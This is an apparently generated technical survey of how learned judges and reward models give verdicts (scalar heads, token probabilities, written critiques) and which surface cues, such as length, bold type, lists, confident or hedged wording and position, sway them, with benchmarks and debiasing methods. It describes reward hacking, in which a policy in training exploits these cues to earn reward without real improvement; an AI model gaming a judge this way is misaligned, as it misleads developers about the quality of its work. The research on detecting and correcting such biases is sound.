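# How a learned judge's output format changes what it can be exploited on

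## Three ways a learned judge can give its verdict

A learned judge is a language model that developers have trained or prompted to rate or compare the answers of other language models. It stands in for human readers, who are slow and expensive, and for ordinary checking programs, which can confirm a sum but cannot tell a good essay from a poor one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of such judges by stage: they help select training data, supply the reward during training, and rank outputs once a model is in use. Researchers also use judges to score models on public tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) presented an early one, the chat evaluation MT-Bench, and studied the judges' biases.

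In ranking, a model writes many solutions to one problem, the judge scores each, and only the top one is kept. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used this method, known as best-of-N, in *Generative Verifiers* to raise the share of grade-school maths problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. In training, the policy (the model under training) writes answers, the judge's verdicts become rewards, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make the rewarded kinds of answer more likely.

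A judge's verdict can be taken from different points in the model's computation. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token they compute a probability for every entry in their vocabulary. In a scalar-head judge, developers replace the text output with a layer that returns one number per answer. Most papers use "reward model" to mean this kind of judge. A token-probability judge keeps the vocabulary, and its user reads the verdict from the probabilities of a few words, such as Yes and No. A written-verdict judge generates text, and a program extracts the verdict from it. If the text contains reasoning before the verdict, the judge is a reasoning judge.

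An example from Zhang and colleagues can be used to compare the three ways. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. Answer A is a solution that gets this right. Answer B, which a model wrote, overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and reaches $42 in tidy, plausible steps.

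### A number from an added layer

A scalar-head judge processes the question together with one answer. At the last token the model holds a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The added layer multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and sums the results, which gives a score r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual way to turn two such scores into a preference, the Bradley-Terry model:

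P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the judge gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69 that A is better. If someone then adds a confident opening to answer B and puts its result in bold, B's score might rise to 1.5. The probability falls to 0.43 and the judge prefers B, the wrong answer, even though its arithmetic has not changed. Features like these, which should not change the verdict, are called cues.

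The judge is trained on pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better, and the optimiser minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss does not distinguish good reasons for the gap between the scores from bad ones. It also does not fix a zero point. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

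Some scalar judges learn instead from single answers marked correct or incorrect, so the score estimates the probability that the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier of this type for comparison. Its score comes from one reserved vocabulary entry, which is arithmetically equivalent to adding a new layer. It gave answer B a score of 0.999.

### The probability of a verdict word

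For a token-probability judge the prompt ends with a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the user looks at the probabilities for the next token without letting the model write anything. Zhang and colleagues take p(Yes) itself as the score. A common variant normalises it:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If answer B gets 0.54 on Yes, 0.36 on No and 0.10 on everything else in the vocabulary, the normalised score is 0.60. (Whether answers with that score turn out right 60% of the time is a matter of calibration, and the formula does not guarantee it.)

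A judge that answers Yes or No needs a rule for which tokens count as each answer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that 765 distinct tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 match No under a naive prefix rule, including " November". In that case, switching between prefix matching and exact matching changed AUROC by at most about 0.001. AUROC measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

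Each token's probability is computed from a raw value called its logit. Dividing as above cancels out the rest of the vocabulary, so the normalised score is sigmoid(logit of Yes − logit of No), which is again the Bradley-Terry curve. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) work this out in *GRAM* for a judge that reads two answers and outputs the letter of the better one. Training it to predict the right letter amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on the two logits. If the training also reserves a small probability ε for the wrong letter, which is called label smoothing, the loss gains a penalty of ε times the logit gap. The mathematics of the two formats is therefore nearly the same, but the usual scalar head produces its score after the model has processed one answer, while the GRAM judge produces its logits after processing both answers and an instruction.

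Token probabilities also work for ratings. If the judge is to answer with a number x, one can take the average of the possible ratings, each weighted by its probability:

expected score = Σ x · p(x)

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed this probability-weighted average for rating summaries and dialogue because one digit, often the 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, tended to dominate the written ratings. Models also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, which produced many ties. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same method to GPT-4o ratings from 0 to 100, where a probability of 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" gives a score of 34.

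An expected score changes whenever the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible scores change. Suppose a judge rates answer B on a ten-point scale, first with no cue, then with a mild cue, then with a strong one.

| Answer B | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Expected score | Most likely written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 7 |
| Mild cue | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 7 |
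| Strong cue | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 8 |

The mild cue raises the expected score by 0.2 points but doesn't change the most likely written score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, feed expected scores into GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of answers to one question (eight in their runs), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the one with the cue scores 7.3 and the other seven score 7.1. After the division, the answer with the cue gets about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. A lead of 0.02 would give the same figures, because the division removes the size of the gap. If the most likely written score were used instead, all eight answers would get a 7 and the cue would have no effect.

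This favors written scores, but only weakly. The strong cue in the table raises the written score by a whole point and the expected score by only 0.3. And a judge that samples its rating, instead of always writing the most likely one, will write 8 in 40% of cases with the mild cue and 30% without it, so on average the cue raises the written score by exactly as much as it raises the expected score.

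The small shifts also carry useful information about quality, but a reward sensitive enough to register them will respond to slight cues too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found the expected score more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without reasoning, the most likely score produced a tie on 17% of the test pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the expected score picked the better answer about 70% of the time.

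### A verdict inside written text

The MT-Bench prompt is a typical request for a written verdict. It instructs the model to compare two answers, explain itself briefly, disregard the answers' order and length, and finish with the letter A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. A program then searches the text for the brackets. For ratings, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this extraction step as scores = extract(critique), where the critique is the judge's text and the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

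Extracting a verdict from generated text can fail, a problem that a scalar head doesn't have. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 experiments, reasoning judges partway through training produced malformed output, such as endless repetition, 5 to 10% of the time. Further training reduced this to below 1%.

In return, the format lets the judge work through a problem before giving its verdict. On the cable problem, Zhang and colleagues' reasoning judge went through answer B step by step, calculated that the bundle costs $16, and wrote "No". Its final score was 0.0015, against the classifier's 0.999. The researchers chose this example to show their method at its best, so it illustrates how reasoning can help, but not how often it does.

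The judge behind that score of 0.0015 wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers then read p(Yes) at the end, averaging it over 32 separately sampled lines of reasoning. The score is therefore not strictly a written verdict. Mixing formats in this way is common. The 2026 training experiments take the expected score from reasoning judges, and some judges write a critique and then pass it to a scalar head.

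In a mixture, the probability no longer measures what it did before. The judge in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had to fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field, so it had already settled on a verdict in its reasoning. The verdict token repeated that verdict, and its probability revealed little about how close the decision had been. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed GPT-4o's distribution over ratings when it scored single answers. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it.

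Averaging over several samples restores some of the spread in scores. In a second example from Zhang and colleagues, a wrong solution to a harder problem scored 0.438, close to what 14 confident Yes verdicts out of 32 would give. Averaging doesn't help with a scalar head, because it returns the same number every time.

### One answer at a time, or two together

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. A pairwise judge sees two answers in the same prompt and chooses between them, so it can favour an answer because of where it appears, which is called position bias. Most of the judges in the 2023 MT-Bench study favoured the first position.

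Suppose a pairwise token-probability judge scores answer A 0.4 logits above answer B, but adds 0.6 to whichever answer comes first. With A first, A leads by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and wins with probability 0.73. With B first, B leads by −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 and wins with probability 0.55, so the judge's pick changes with the order. If A had been better by 1.0, it would have won in both orders, because the bonus can overturn only a gap smaller than itself. A judge's measured position bias therefore depends on how close the test pairs are.

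A common remedy is to run both orders and average the results. Answer A then scores (0.73 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.59 and wins. Written verdicts give less to average, so if each order favors a different answer, the result is a tie. GRAM compares each new answer with a reference answer in both orders and uses the mean as its score.

A judge that sees only one answer at a time cannot be biased by the order of the answers, whatever its output format. Zhong and colleagues list scalar heads that take pairs as input, so the format does not show whether a judge sees answers one at a time. The label "pointwise" does not show this either. Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a judge that gives every answer its own score but can read several in one prompt, and they shuffle the answers between samples to avoid position effects. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias towards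 "answer-order" in reward models. If a model sees only one answer, an effect of that name would have to come from an order inside the text, such as the order of the options in a question.

### Flips and false positives

A flip is a verdict that reverses when only a cue or the order of the answers changes. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli point out in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) that when the order is swapped, a judge that must choose one of two answers flips exactly when it picks the same slot both times. The flip rate is then the rate at which position decided the outcome.

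For cues it helps to know in which direction the verdict went. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, count only the harmful direction:

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts right before the cue and wrong after it / verdicts right before the cue

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 of 4,504 pairs correctly at first. Cues changed 384 of those verdicts (10.2%) from right to wrong. Another 291 verdicts changed from wrong to right, so the plain flip rate across all pairs was 15%. Counting only verdicts that were correct at first separates bias from simple error. If a judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 before any cue is added, the cause is weak arithmetic.

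The measure can miss a bias toward the second position. Zhou and colleagues put the better answer first in the original pair and second in the altered one, so a judge that always chose the second answer would get every original pair wrong and have no correct verdicts that could flip. Chance can also add to any flip count, because a judge that samples its text may change its verdict even when the input stays the same.

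Judges that accept or reject single answers need another measure, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It is easy to confuse with precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts all 900 plus 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Its precision is almost 95%, but its false-positive rate is 50%. With a scalar or probability score, the false-positive rate also depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

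### Fixed tests and a policy that searches

These measures describe a judge's performance on answers collected beforehand. A policy in training produces its own answers, and more of whatever gets rewarded. For example, a judge might accept wrong answers only when they contain a certain odd string, which appears in one of every thousand wrong answers in the test set. Its measured false-positive rate is 0.1%. If the policy happens to write the string once and gets a reward, it will write the string more often, and the judge may eventually accept nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed. This is reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure.

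Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a judge with better test accuracy could train a worse policy. They studied judges that compare maths answers with a known solution. Fine-tuning one such judge raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy trained with it peaked at 55.6% on maths tests, against 57.3% with the original judge. Similarly, in the 2026 experiments on reasoning judges, fine-tuned judges with and without reasoning agreed with a stronger reference judge to a similar degree, but the policies trained on them turned out very differently.

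A judge can also show a bias on fixed pairs that a policy can't exploit. If the trainer shuffles the order of the answers, position bias only adds noise to the reward, because the policy can't control which slot its answer gets. A policy can exploit biases in how the judge treats length, tone and formatting, because it controls those features of its answers.

### Why comparisons rarely isolate the format

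Isolating the effect of output format would require two judges that differ in nothing else. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) shows how hard that is to arrange. Its scalar heads start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The team tried to build a written-verdict judge from the same model, failed, and switched to a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model. The two judges therefore differ in size, earlier training and learning method as well as in output format. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, all seven scalar heads are built on models of about 8 billion parameters, while the written-verdict judges include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

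GRAM comes closer to a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar head and a token-probability judge on the same preference data. The scalar head was more accurate on new pairs from the same source, while the token-probability judge was more accurate on pairs from other sources. But the scalar head took one answer at a time as input, while the token-probability judge took two, and the researchers suggest that this more varied input helped the token-probability judge generalise. In the 2026 training experiments, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges share base models, which removes one difference. But only the reasoning judges were trained on the stronger judge's reasoning text.

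Researchers also use "discriminative" inconsistently. Zhong et al., Zhou et al. and Wang et al. use it for a judge with a scalar output, while Huang et al. use it for a judge that outputs a short verdict without reasoning first. Huang et al. found their discriminative judges notably harder to fool with strings such as empty characters and garbled text, but this result concerns the absence of reasoning and is not evidence about scalar heads.

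## Scalar heads: which surface features raise the score

### How style gets into the weights

A scalar head learns from labelled pairs of answers in which style and quality are mixed together. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements of open preference datasets in which the longer answer was chosen 56 to 63% of the time. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones, lists in 38.8% and 31.7%, and exclamation marks in 18.5% and 15.8%. The gap for bold type was much wider when GPT-4 judged answers on the AlpacaEval test, at 42.8% against 16.8%.

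These gaps don't prove that anyone judged badly. A longer answer often contains more, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. But the training loss treats every difference between two answers alike: for each pair, the optimiser moves the added layer's weights in proportion to

(1 − P) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the hidden state and P is the probability that the judge already gives to the chosen answer. If some direction in the hidden state tracks length, every pair in which the longer answer won adds weight to that direction, and every pair in which it lost takes some away.

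Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs and the judge can detect only length. Training settles on a score lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the longer answer, because the predicted win probability is then sigmoid(0.41) = 0.60. If the judge could also measure quality perfectly, and the labels depended on quality alone, the lead for length would shrink to zero. Real judges measure quality imperfectly, so length keeps some value as indirect evidence of the quality they miss. The same is true of bold type and a confident tone.

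### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a judge favour a format. They started from UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the format under study. Then they mixed in a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold type, or a list. After training, they measured how often the judge chose the formatted version in 200 other pairs of the same kind. An unbiased judge would choose it about half the time.

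| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest addition in the table is at most about 500 pairs. These pairs were unusually effective for training because the answers in each pair differed in only one way, while an ordinary pair has many differences that could explain the label. The deletions had also removed every pair in which a formatted answer lost. The result shows how little biased data is enough when nothing contradicts it, but a natural dataset would usually contain some contradictory examples.

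Scalar heads already in use showed biases of similar size. FsfairX, built on Llama 3 8B, scored the bold version of an answer higher 95.5% of the time and the list version higher 68.5% of the time. It scored the version with emojis higher 15% of the time and the version with exclamation marks higher 28.5% of the time. In its training data, emojis and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected answers (15.9% against 15.4% for exclamation marks). So a surface feature can also lower a score, and a judge can have a large bias even when the imbalance in its training data is small.

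A policy can pick up these preferences quickly because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the verdicts of their biased judges, the policies used more bold type and lists, even with the judge whose training data contained neither. The effect was stronger when the judge kept scoring new answers during training than when it scored one batch at the start.

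### What a single number hides

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a scalar head, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, scored three one-sentence answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong and lowered the score to 4.47. A third version, which kept the error and added a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66.

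The factual error lowered the score by 0.01, and the empty clause raised it by 0.19. We can separate these effects only because the answers differ in one respect at a time. A user who saw only the correct answer and the third version would find the wrong one ahead by 0.18, and couldn't tell whether the cause was its length, a learned error about physics, or a higher score for the word "paradoxical". The head outputs a single weighted sum of all the contributions, with no text to explain it.

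Researchers therefore have to work out the reason by experiment. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidate explanations for a judge's preference between two answers and tests each with counterfactual rewrites in both directions. An explanation counts as a potential bias only if it passes that test and the judge's preference disagrees with the human one. The second condition is there because a judge may be right to reward a feature.

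### RM-Bench: style set against correctness

RM-Bench turns the cat example into a benchmark. It pairs a correct (or appropriate) answer with a wrong one for each question in chat, maths, code and safety. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both answers, so the judge can't succeed by recognising the stronger author. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in plainer styles to give three versions: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Every correct version is compared with every wrong version, which makes nine comparisons per question.

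| | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Wrong, long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, long** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, long and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in the hard ones. In the normal comparisons, the styles match. A judge that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three.

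The best judge on average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%, so it chose the wrong answer more than twice as often as the right one.

Scores have since risen a great deal, but unevenly. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists averages from June 2026 of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 82.6% for the version built on Qwen3-8B, and 75.4% for the much larger INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Because the average is the mean of three splits, 92.8% implies at least 78% on hard comparisons, even with perfect scores on the other two. For the 70-billion-parameter judge, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured only 52.4% on hard comparisons, against 92.8% on easy ones. Size doesn't explain the difference, and Wang,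 Donoway and Murfet point to how the Skywork V2 team curated its training data, selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million.

Some evidence suggests that these scores matter for training. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the policies' performance on other tasks (p = 0.07). The correlation for RewardBench, an older benchmark, was 0.21. Neither figure is precise because the comparison used only four reward models.

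### What remained in the 2026 audit

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Fein and colleagues tested five scalar heads on a wider set of cues, including the Skywork V2 Llama model that averages 92.8% on RM-Bench.

The length test used grade-school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct answer of some 170 to 180 words, plus a padded correct answer averaging 477 words. Padding changed how all five judges scored the correct answer. The oldest judge, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer over the wrong one far more readily when the correct answer was padded. Several newer judges chose it less readily when it was padded, and sometimes preferred the concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

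Agreement with the user was a larger problem. The researchers took questions that a judge answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The judges then favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, and the Skywork V2 Llama model did so in 31%. The "answer-order" bias in the audit comes from the order of options within the text of a multiple-choice question. When the researchers moved the correct option among positions A to D, the results varied by 2 to 28% across positions.

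The most novel finding is that judges' scores correlate weakly, on average, with how much an answer's style resembles a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing the probability each of ten models assigned to an answer with the median of the other models. Over 4,800 answers, the correlation averaged about 0.1 in size for every judge, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the judge ranks answers. For particular combinations of judge and model, it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4 to 16% of the variation.

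The average effect is small, and it may be partly legitimate, because the answers came from 24 models of differing ability and the analysis does not control for quality. If one model's style is common among good answers, a judge that scored only quality would also show a correlation with that style. The larger values still matter for anyone who trains a policy from one of the favoured model families.

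### Confident, plain and hedged answers

In the same audit, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer had this hedge and the wrong one did not, the judges' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five judges also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Preferring directness is reasonable when both answers are correct, but here it gives a wrong answer a higher score for expressing no doubt.

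*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with emphatic markers of certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones. Human labellers showed a similar pattern: they chose plain text slightly more often than emphatic text and disfavoured hedges. Training a policy against such a judge should therefore discourage "perhaps" without encouraging "definitely". *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment by Hosking and colleagues in which human preference scores gave too much weight to assertiveness relative to factual accuracy. The two findings are compatible, since a plain statement already sounds assertive.

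Numerical confidence affects scores differently from emphatic wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence rating, such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2", to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

The effect of this on a policy is harder to establish. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary training with a reward model makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell on most of the tests. On grade-school maths with reasoning, it dropped from 43.7 to 25.7 points, but accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% in the same run. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error,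 which went from about 98% to nearly 100%. In that case, calibration improved because the model answered more questions correctly, while its stated confidence stayed near 100%.

In some runs, some of the training prompts asked the policy to state its confidence, so the judge scored those statements directly. With an unrepaired judge, the AUROC of Llama3-8B's stated confidence fell on all six test sets when the model answered without reasoning. On science questions it fell from 0.61 to 0.50, which is chance. With the same prompts and a repaired judge, AUROC was higher on five of the six sets, which suggests that the judge, not the prompts, was the main cause of the drop.

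The repair was a further round of training on the same answers with high and low confidence attached. The loss rewarded the judge for preferring high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On the maths test with reasoning, it cut the policy's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the judge alone and changing the reward:

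reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score after a program has removed the confidence statement. An answer that scores 1 point above average earns a bonus of 0.8 for stating 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8. This adjustment usually reduced calibration error too, but it uses the judge's score as a stand-in for correctness. If padding has raised that score, the policy earns a bonus for stating high confidence in a padded answer.

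### Separating style from quality during training

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) gives the judge two output heads, one for quality and one for length. One loss trains the sum of their scores to predict human preferences. A second loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation upwards. After training, the developer discards the length head.

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to formatting. Their unrepaired judge chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. After the repair, the figures were 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved. Deleting every pair that contained the formats also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. The method needs a feature that a program can count and that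 is present in each training batch. Bold type is rare, so the team had to regroup the data. When they skipped this step for bold type, accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 98.3% to 84.2%.

Adding more outputs is not enough without the second loss. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety questions. In maths and code, the scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

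Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct the question from the answer, which avoids having to name the unwanted features. They reason that padding and flattery carry little information about what the user asked. They include the reconstruction error in the judge's training loss, and RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In safety cases, a proper refusal can look off-topic, so the researchers switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the human label.

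### Correcting the score afterwards

The easiest correction is to subtract a length penalty from the score without changing the judge. Shinoda and colleagues compared two such methods with their own, CIRM. The first subtracts 0.001 points per character. The second fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. CIRM instead finds the neurons whose activity correlates most with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or overlap with the question, and fixes each at its median value. The three rows below for corrected judges all use FsfairX and RM-Bench.

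| FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing a judge's bias should lower its accuracy on easy comparisons, because part of its earlier success came from style that happened to favor the correct answer. Shinoda and colleagues instead treat that loss as a drawback that their method avoids. A better sign of reduced bias is whether accuracy on the three splits converges. By that standard, the length penalty helped, the length curve overcorrected into a bias against elaborate answers, and CIRM left this judge's bias unchanged. On a second judge, CIRM slightly narrowed the gap between easy and hard, from 41.0 to 38.6 points. Policies trained on FsfairX's preferences had a slightly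 higher raw win rate with CIRM (51.2%, against 49.7% without it), but their answers were almost as long as before.

Fein and colleagues intervene at the last step before the score. They average the hidden states of padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and treat the difference as the direction that encodes length. Call it p, scaled to length 1. Removing that direction from the hidden state before the final weights w apply gives

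w · (h − (p · h) p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h

The right-hand side shows that this is the same as editing the weights once, which is possible because a scalar head's verdict is a single weighted sum. The correction works in both directions, so it also helps judges that penalise length too much. When judges chose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction worked less well for agreement with the user. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse. The strength of the correction also has to be chosen carefully. Removing the direction for stated confidence doubled one judge's ability to match confidence to correctness but cut another's from a correlation of 0.35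 to 0.13.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) chooses which corrections to apply for each dataset. It prepares one edit to the final weights for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, hedging and flattery, and sets the edit's strength so that accuracy on validation data falls by no more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the edits for the top few. This requires no preference labels for the new data. Across five judges, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard split, by 18.0 on a set of human votes in which style conflicts with preference, and by 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench.

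In two of those three tests, the worse answer always has the favored style. The length curve above shows that a judge can gain 30 points on such cases by acquiring the opposite bias, so the training results are more reassuring. The average answer of a Qwen3-4B policy grew from 274 to 331 words with the original judge, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, an independent evaluator, rated the quality of the policy trained with the edited judge higher (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and found less flattery. For a Llama policy, quality was the same under both judges, and answers were again shorter with the edited one.

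### Reweighting the training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet look for the training pairs that produce the bias. They sample many copies of a trained judge with slightly altered parameters. If the copies that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on RM-Bench's hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on the hard split. They measure this effect by the covariance between the two losses, which they call a susceptibility. Using the susceptibilities for all 74,508 pairs, they solve for the pair weights that should raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. They then retrain with these weights, swapping the labels on the roughly 5% of pairs whose weight is negative.

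On a judge built on Gemma 2 9B, hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% and normal accuracy fell slightly to 69.1%. The splits moved much closer together, as they should. Because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test, RewardBench 2 is a useful separate check, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but barely moved from 29% in code.

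The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these questions, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal. Accuracy on the easy comparisons in this group fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this by experiment. A second version with separate targets for each subject gave a smaller gain on hard comparisons (10.2 points) and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

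Correcting one feature may also push a policy towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty removes hedges, because they take up words, and so pushes the policy further towards the confident tone that the judge already rewards. The experiment covers one dataset, one reward model and one policy, and does not directly measure whether the policy comes to rely more on stated confidence. Still, the argument fits how the score works, because a length penalty does not change the weight on confidence, so a policy can still earn reward from it.

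## Token probabilities: what goes wrong when the verdict is read without generation

Developers have to train a scalar head before it can score anything, but any language model can serve as a token-probability judge without further training if the user can see its probabilities.

### Where developers use this readout

Reading the verdict from token probabilities takes a single pass over the prompt and no parsing, and it gives a finer score than a whole-number rating.

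The default judge for AlpacaEval 2.0 in the *alpaca eval* package is a "weighted" GPT-4 Turbo annotator. Villuri and colleagues report that the test's headline win rate comes from the probabilities at a single output token. Constrained decoding produces the same kind of verdict by blocking every token except the permitted ones. If only A and B are permitted, the judge must output one of them, whatever it would otherwise have written. *TOPReward* (2026) reads a token probability to score robots. It shows a vision-language model a video of an attempted task and uses the log probability of "True" as the reward.

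These systems prompt an existing model. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the judge to output Yes after correct solutions and No after wrong ones. Without any reasoning, this judge ranked solutions about as well as the scalar classifier, or slightly better. It was also trained to write correct solutions, which improved its judging, so the small advantage may not come from the output format. The Yes/No fine-tuning also teaches the judge to put its verdict where the user will read it, which a prompted judge has not been trained to do.

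The benefit of using probabilities varies. In *G-EVAL*, Liu and colleagues found that weighting the ratings by probability raised GPT-3.5's rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.346 to 0.401, but raised GPT-4's only from 0.502 to 0.514. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from the frequencies of 20 sampled ratings, which amounts to averaging written verdicts.

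### A first token that is not a verdict

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) lists the token probabilities for one of ChatGPT's ratings. The reply was most likely to open with the word "Score" (77%) or with two asterisks (22%), which begin bold type. The digit 3 was the fifth most likely opening, at 0.06%. The actual rating, also a 3, was the fourth token of the reply.

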